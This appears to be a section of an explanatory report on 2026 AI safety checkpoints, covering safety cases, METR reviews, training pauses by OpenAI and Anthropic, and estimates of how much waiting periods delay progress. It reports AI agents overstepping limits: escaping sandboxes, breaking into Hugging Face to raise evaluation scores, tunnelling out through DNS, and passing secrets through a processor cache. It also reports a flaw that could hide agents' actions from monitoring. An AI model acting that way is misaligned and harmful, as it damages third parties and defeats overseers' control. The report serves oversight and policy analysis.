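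### Safety cases before training continues

The 30-minute rule applies to a run that is already under way. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a check on whether a run should start or continue. The check is based on the safety case, a practice from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies this kind of argument earlier, before the model is complete.

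OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

The argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff would look for exercises in which a model can earn its reward by cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and would block the run if this recognition exceeded set limits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports another rule, that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the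 model to write reasoning that earns better grades, making that reasoning less informative for monitoring.

To test containment, OpenAI would first analyse the safety of the exercise itself, then use saved versions of the model in training to attack the sandboxes meant to hold it. It would also store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, and aim for monitoring that misses as few known kinds of misbehaviour as possible.

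The most important change is in who can refuse a training run. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the safety case would write a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately. The training team would have to answer the report. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. SAG, by contrast, can only make recommendations under the 2025 framework. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee would see the case, and auditors would get enough access to check its claims. If someone later found a flaw that undermined the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

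The senior leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. That gives the people who most want the run to go ahead a personal reason to get the case right. It could also give them a reason to play down an incident, and OpenAI tries to counter this with written investigations and public disclosure. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also describes how OpenAI would track where it had used a model's output, for example to produce training data or to grade other models, so that it could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

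The guidelines apply to RL training but not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In the article on Astra 6.1, Mowshowitz was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of the practice at the time. OpenAI was already implementing the recommendations when it published them, and in November it listed safety cases among its new processes.

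### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers had examined the companies' evidence before. For a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. In a pilot that spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

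In its next large review, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI itself. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithms, staff surveys and internal documents. It held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with the two researchers it considered best informed in the company on the subject. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews.

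METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

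Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who could test only the products on sale would have underestimated the pace.

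The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Further automation could push the figure up. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because the answers took little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. It saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

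The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had an agreed right to redact, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose how much access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing the methods could increase the risk METR was studying. But it does not explain why a government agency bound to secrecy could not see the full text,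 which Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena.

### What Anthropic promised in September

McCandlish also said the METR review was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer. Amodei had committed the company to that programme on 12 September, a month after METR's review began. Anthropic promised the evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

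By early winter, Mowshowitz complained that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies were letting evaluators in, but without the full access they had promised. The explanation offered was cost, inconvenience and the protection of intellectual property, not bad faith. McCandlish's defence of the redactions, made weeks earlier, answers only part of this complaint because it concerns what the public may read, not what evaluators may see. The METR review was a different arrangement, so it cannot settle the matter either, but it does show that even a company that wants a review will hold some things back.

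Employee-like access is also ambiguous, because companies often restrict sensitive projects to staff who need to know about them. An evaluator could have the same access as most employees and still not see the model that matters most.

### Who pays, who appoints and what a reviewer can do

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. A developer that METR criticises therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can choose not to invite METR back, and without access METR would have little to review. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company also decides whether to involve outside evaluators. It brings them in when it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and a suitable third party is available.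 SAG may ask for an independent expert's opinion but does not have to.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in July 2026. AI companies would fund a standards body to test their models, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Shared funding would make it harder for one company to punish a critical reviewer, though the industry would still be paying for its own reviewers.

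Developers also often read a review before the public does. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public version of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some details and longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato thought it was reasonable for a company to review the text of a public report that was not intended as robust formal oversight. By the same reasoning, a report used to decide whether training may continue would need stronger protection from the company's edits.

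A reviewer can still publish its opinions if the developer ignores them. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR had no power to stop the models in question. A reviewer would need a contract or a law to give it that power.

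Publication helps only if outsiders can tell that something is wrong. TechTrenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, makes this point about the company's November announcement that it had delayed its next pretraining run. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to begin. Mowshowitz similarly worries that a company whose risk reports are independently audited could write one report to satisfy the law and keep another for its real decisions.

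The METR review led to a test of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the review as her colleagues' work, read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. She could say so publicly but could not make Anthropic act. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would give its own account of where it stood against the policy.

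## What happened when developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the known stops in 2026. A test result or a capability threshold halted the work in a few cases, as the companies' published policies describe. More often, the company stopped after an incident or because its leaders chose to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training for several research models that it did not intend to release. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the activity mainly to one of the research models. The agents were trying to score higher on the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

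A review before release could not have caught the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in. Its internal monitoring had focused on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, so it missed some of the other work in which models used tools.

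OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while engineers hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. OpenAI said in September that the pause "did not halt all research". Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

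The exact dates of the pause are unclear. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, but the company did not publish its account until 18 August. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report that draws on the Guardian, says OpenAI still would not say when the slowdown had begun or when work would return to its normal pace. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. That is compatible with Altman's remark if OpenAI was already planning some of the safeguards and the break-in brought them forward.

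OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. If the hold on the large run began with the two-week pause, it lasted more than four weeks.

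### Astra reaches the Critical level

The clearest example of a stop at a published threshold began on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

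OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection for the weights. By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standard, but OpenAI said "a significant number of workloads" were still on hold. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

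This was a partial stop, although OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it specified them at once and halted only the work that lacked them. Under a stricter reading, it would have had to stop all development of Astra. OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, and in the same post it said the safeguards were already good enough for release.

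By then OpenAI had much more evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

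OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra's result is less reassuring if it recognised that it was being tested.

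Under the conditions of the sign-off, OpenAI planned to release Astra with safeguards strict enough to interrupt some legitimate work, and to open its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. Other defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

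### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next stop followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the environment's DNS service, which translates web names into addresses, was passing queries outside the environment, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. These details come from Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), a Spanish-language trade report.

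OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) linked the pause to a wider set of disclosures, including that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI kept some of its strongest models working on security tests because it needed them to look for vulnerabilities. Teams of agents attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure and found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, models on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. One model changed the cache's contents, and the other worked out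 the message from the memory's response times. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web systems use.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which matches a pause that began on the day of the incident. Frontier models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored web pages. OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped.

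OpenAI justified resuming by saying its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from its monitoring, according to The Tribune. This standard is modest because it allows for difficult routes and for easy ones that monitoring would detect. In September, monitoring detected the escape quickly, but the run still continued for hours. Resuming was therefore safe only if the automatic stop now worked. OpenAI said it had improved its shutdown systems.

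On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, said that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

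OpenAI plans to include attacks by its own agents in the tests used to decide whether a new training run can continue, which would turn an emergency measure into a regular checkpoint.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because of the model's poor alignment results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful in an agent, but OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against unauthorised behaviour.

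The tests found the problem before customers had the model, which is the purpose of a checkpoint. Jain's wording suggests that OpenAI already had a standard, but outsiders don't know the pass mark, so they cannot tell how far short the model fell. It's also unclear whether the decision is final. Beaumont called it a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, said the release was scrapped. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. Jackson gave the company credit but argued that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

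### Anthropic's stops

In an October post on X, quoted by TechTrenches, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check the February date, because Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, when it called the model too dangerous for the public. TechTrenches also reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. A developer that holds back a model still has to protect it from unauthorised use.

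Anthropic's summer pause resembled OpenAI's. In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause applied to reinforcement learning environments that the company considered higher-risk.

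Anthropic said that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. About 150 product engineers moved to security work, but that shift began in April, so the summer pause cannot have caused all of it.

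In the autumn, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

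This delay comes at an earlier stage than any of the other stops. The next model does not exist yet, so Anthropic has no test results for it and is judging only its own readiness to build it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reported that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. TechTrenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the company has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. The hold did not affect Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

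Much less is documented about Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, but that is not evidence that their employers stopped any work. There may have been other pauses, since developers do not have to announce them.

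### Few of the stops were planned

The table sorts nine stops by cause. "Choice" means the company stopped without an incident or a known rule that required it.

| Stop | Stage | Set off by | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra | Training, internal use and release | Capability threshold | From 7 August; restricted release announced 1 September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Alignment tests | No end date |
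| OpenAI: RL on models meant for deployment | Training | Incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | Training | Incident | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: most capable models | Training, evaluation and internal use | Incident | 11 days |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Training | Incident | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: Mythos | Release | Choice | February to June |
| Anthropic: next model | Pretraining | Choice | At least six weeks |
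| Anthropic: new frontier models | Release | Choice | Still in force on 30 November |

Only two of the nine stops came from a threshold or test, while four followed incidents and three were choices. The categories are not exact. OpenAI's two-week pause and its hold on the largest run could count as one stop, and concern about Astra contributed to both. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what the model could do, so that stop would belong in the first group if the company was applying an internal rule. Some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the open letter, which more than 1,100 employees had signed.

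All four stops that followed incidents affected training or testing, and no incident prompted any of the decisions to hold back a release. This is probably because developers had built their reviews around release. They had fewer rules for training, and they found the gaps when an agent got out. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September are meant to move some of this scrutiny to before and during a run.

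These proportions are weak evidence about how well planned checkpoints work in general. The table lists only stops, so it leaves out every checkpoint that let work continue, rightly or wrongly. Incidents are also harder to keep quiet, especially when they affect another company. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The cases do show that the checkpoints in place by mid-2026 failed to prevent serious incidents during training and testing.

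OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the escape in September, but that escape was less serious than the July incident. The agents in July broke into other companies' systems, while the one in September asked a chatbot questions and set off an alert within minutes. The safeguards OpenAI added over the summer probably helped, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison can't show how much.

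### The problem of verification

An outsider can't tell how long a voluntary delay lasted without knowing when work began and when it would otherwise have begun. The second date exists only in the company's plans. Training schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or software faults. If a run was due on 20 November and the chips arrived on 11 December, a start on 1 January would be six weeks late, but only the last three weeks would be voluntary.

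TechTrenches raised this problem about Anthropic's pretraining delay. Going by the published months, the move from November to January could be a delay of anywhere from 32 to 91 days, and the six-week minimum comes only from Anthropic's statement. TechTrenches also observes that the company's 2026 warnings tended to come close to product launches or financing events, though it cannot prove that anyone timed them deliberately. A developer may benefit from presenting an ordinary delay as caution.

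The best evidence that the delay happened is that Anthropic disclosed it to investors. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month", partly to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even TechTrenches believes Anthropic rescheduled something.

Legal liability for the prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but much of the account remains unchecked. The prospectus gives a minimum length for the delay but not the original date. Anthropic also filed it before November, while the delay was still a plan that the company could later change without having lied. The prospectus cannot show whether the extra security work was enough, and it is no evidence for OpenAI's account of its own pauses.

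Outsiders can sometimes check the work done during a stop. Brotli's developers published corrected versions on 21 October, and the Node.js project, which uses Brotli, credited OpenAI's researchers with reporting the flaw. These records confirm part of OpenAI's account, but Diario TI notes that they cannot show how well the whole security system works. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes were to internal systems, so outsiders would need access to the company to check them.

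A partial pause is even harder to measure. A company can halt one run and use the same chips for another, so two weeks without RL on certain models may delay its research by much less. An evaluator would need the schedule written before the pause, a record of how the company used its chips during it, and the conditions for restarting. An embedded evaluator with full access could see all three and confirm the length of the delay without publishing anything commercially sensitive.

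Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. It would also help if developers announced when they restart training. OpenAI's September pause was public by 25 September, but the company did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so outsiders had no confirmation for three weeks that the pause had ended.

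## How much time checkpoints cost

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Staff carried on with other work during the stop, and some of it may save time later, so the stop could delay the next model by much less than 11 days. A stop can also cause a delay longer than the stop itself, for instance if a team loses its turn on a shared cluster of chips.

### Testing, review, repair and retesting

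Every checkpoint takes time for testing, which includes elicitation, and for review, in which people study the results and decide. If they find a fault, the developer also needs time to repair it and test the model again. On average:

length of a stop = testing + review + c × (repair + retesting)

In an invented example, testing takes 10 days and review takes 4. Reviewers have a one-in-five chance of sending the model back, which adds 30 days of repair and 10 of retesting. The average stop is 14 + 0.2 × 40 = 22 days, but each stop would last either 14 days or 54, which makes it hard to book chips and staff for the next training run.

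OpenAI announced a restricted release 25 days after its first warning about Astra's cyber ability. Testing, repair and review overlapped, so the 25 days do not divide neatly between them.

More testers and chips can shorten some tests. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model on exam questions at once, but testing how an agent behaves over a week-long task takes about a week. Some faults appear only when many copies work together, when a task is very long or when a model keeps memories between tasks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore suggests that the minimum testing period may have to grow as models improve.

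Repair takes the least predictable amount of time. Engineers might tighten a filter in days, while changing the model's behaviour can take weeks of further training. Retesting is quick only if the repair changed nothing else, which is hard to establish after further training because correcting one behaviour can alter others.

### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Extra days on that chain delay the finish, but other steps have slack to absorb them.

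A company that has just trained a model might need 90 days to prepare data and install chips for the next one. During that time, it also wants the new model to write training exercises for its successor, a job that takes 80 days. Without a checkpoint, both jobs are done by day 90. If reviewers first hold the new model for 20 days, the exercises are ready on day 100 and the next run starts 10 days late. If the exercises took only 60 days, the same hold would not delay the next run.

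Delaying a finished model's public release usually doesn't delay the next model, because the company can keep using the finished one to build it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as a way of slowing AI, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. One counterargument is that developers need customers to use their models in order to learn what works outside programming. If so, delaying a release would eventually delay later models too. Lost revenue could also delay them by leaving less money for chips.

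Even a delay to pretraining may have little effect if the research behind it continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Eli Lifland, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

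Developers can shorten the delay a checkpoint causes by doing much of the work early. They can harden security and draft the safety case before a training run begins, and test saved copies of the model while training continues. Tests of the finished model, and the decision that depends on them, have to wait until training ends.

A rule can shorten the wait after training by starting the test period before training ends. If a 60-day test period begins with a saved copy of the model, and training continues for another 40 days, only 20 days remain when the model is finished. But reviewers will have spent most of the period studying a model with 40 days' less training than the one they are asked to approve. One of annawang's suggestions is to accept an earlier copy only if it is similar enough to the final model, though someone would still have to decide what counts as similar.

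### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed number of days during which the developer may not use a new model for a stated purpose, however good the early test results are. This protects reviewers from pressure to finish sooner. Unlike a sign-off, a waiting period ends on a known date and does not itself require anyone to approve the model.

Anthropic adopted a checkpoint in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

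Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. His proposal, quoted in Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, starts at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency increase this substantially. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Without it, a company could set a new model to work on its successor the day training ended, before anyone had checked whether the model might sabotage the work.

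For two weeks, the exemption for safety work gives alignment and security teams a better model than capability researchers have. It also creates a loophole. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction is often unclear. For example, a method that stops models from cheating on programming exercises makes them both safer and more useful.

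Under annawang's stricter design, nobody could use a new model inside the company for anything except safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would begin when an auditor received a hash from the developer, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. If the developer changed the weights, the hash would no longer match. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. It would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

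The design lets developers continue training a model while it waits. If each wait blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused in the meantime.

### How far a wait sets research back

Research continues during a waiting period because staff can still use the previous model. Each wait therefore costs only the difference in speed between working with the old model and working with the new one:

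days lost = W × (1 − s)

A wait of W days sets research back by W(1 − s) days, where s is the speed of research with the old model as a share of its speed with the new one. If the new model makes research 25% faster, s is 0.8 and a 60-day wait sets research back 12 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the same wait sets it back 30 days. The setback is the full 60 days only if nobody can make progress without the new model.

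*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much repeated waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock took the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development and added a wait before a company could use each new frontier model in its own research. In the resulting projections, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They attribute the small effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

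The 60-day wait is more than four times as long as the 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times as much delay. This is probably because a long wait slows progress in general, so the older model falls less far behind for each extra day. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, since longer waits add less delay per day.

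These results depend on the underlying forecasting model, which starts with an estimate of how much effective compute AI would need to take over coding at a leading company. The group first based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. But nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and have also tried using revenue.

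In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. The forecast timelines became much shorter in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. The faster AI takes over research, the more a developer loses by working with a month-old model.

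Lifland's own estimates roughly agree with Gould and Bostock but use the same group's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of wide ranges.

Häggström used a much simpler method. Suppose six more generations of Claude will pass between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point when Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If all progress halts during each 14-day wait, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days.

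| Estimate | Event delayed | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Häggström | Loss of control over AI | 84 days | 360 days (60-day wait, by the same sum) |

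Häggström's figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's for the same 14 days, mainly because it leaves out the work that continues on the old model. Häggström knew this and chose assumptions favourable to Anthropic to argue that even then the total delay would be less than three months. The weak point is the number of generations, since Häggström thinks six may be far too many, while a rule that counted every small upgrade as a new model could require dozens of waits. With frequent small upgrades, though, the old model would be almost as good as the new one, so each wait would slow work very little.

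Gould and Bostock allow for continued research but rely on one contested picture of how AI research works. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) builds a variant in which AI is slower to learn which experimental results will prove valuable in real use, because this is hard to measure and easy to fake. In this variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if AI learns this kind of judgement as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. This one assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait.

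Gould and Bostock compared the same forecast with and without the wait, so an error in the arrival date does not necessarily mean an equal error in the delay. But the delay depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which is what ronbodkin disputes. It also depends on compliance. If staff used the new model for capability work under the safety exemption, the delay would be shorter than any figure in the table.

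People also disagree about whether a delay is good or bad. Gould and Bostock consider 126 days a disappointing benefit because they ask whether waiting gives enough time to make AI safe. A developer that wanted only a thorough review would consider the same 126 days a modest drawback, spread over every model between now and superintelligence.

### Chips, staff and users

A developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. On a hypothetical cluster that costs $5 billion a year, 14 idle days would waste about $190 million and 60 days about $820 million. These are upper limits, because the developer can use the chips during a waiting period to serve customers, run safety tests or try smaller experiments.

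Monitoring uses chips too. If OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% applied to everything a company did, the company would get 1 / 1.2, or 83%, as much useful work from the same chips. If its computing power grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, about the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, it would take ln(1.2) / ln(2.8) = 0.18 years, or about 65 days, to make up the loss.

The actual setback is smaller because the overhead does not apply to pretraining and other unmonitored work. It also happens only once if the overhead stays at 20%, because computing power keeps growing at the same rate from a slightly lower level. A rule that slowed the growth itself would cause a far larger setback. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Some forecasters dispute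 the model's assumption that researchers need computing power for experiments to make progress on algorithms.

Safety work also takes people away from other projects. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that more than 100 others were moving, including several senior leaders of capability work. Staff who know how to train frontier models are scarce, so the moves could slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay.

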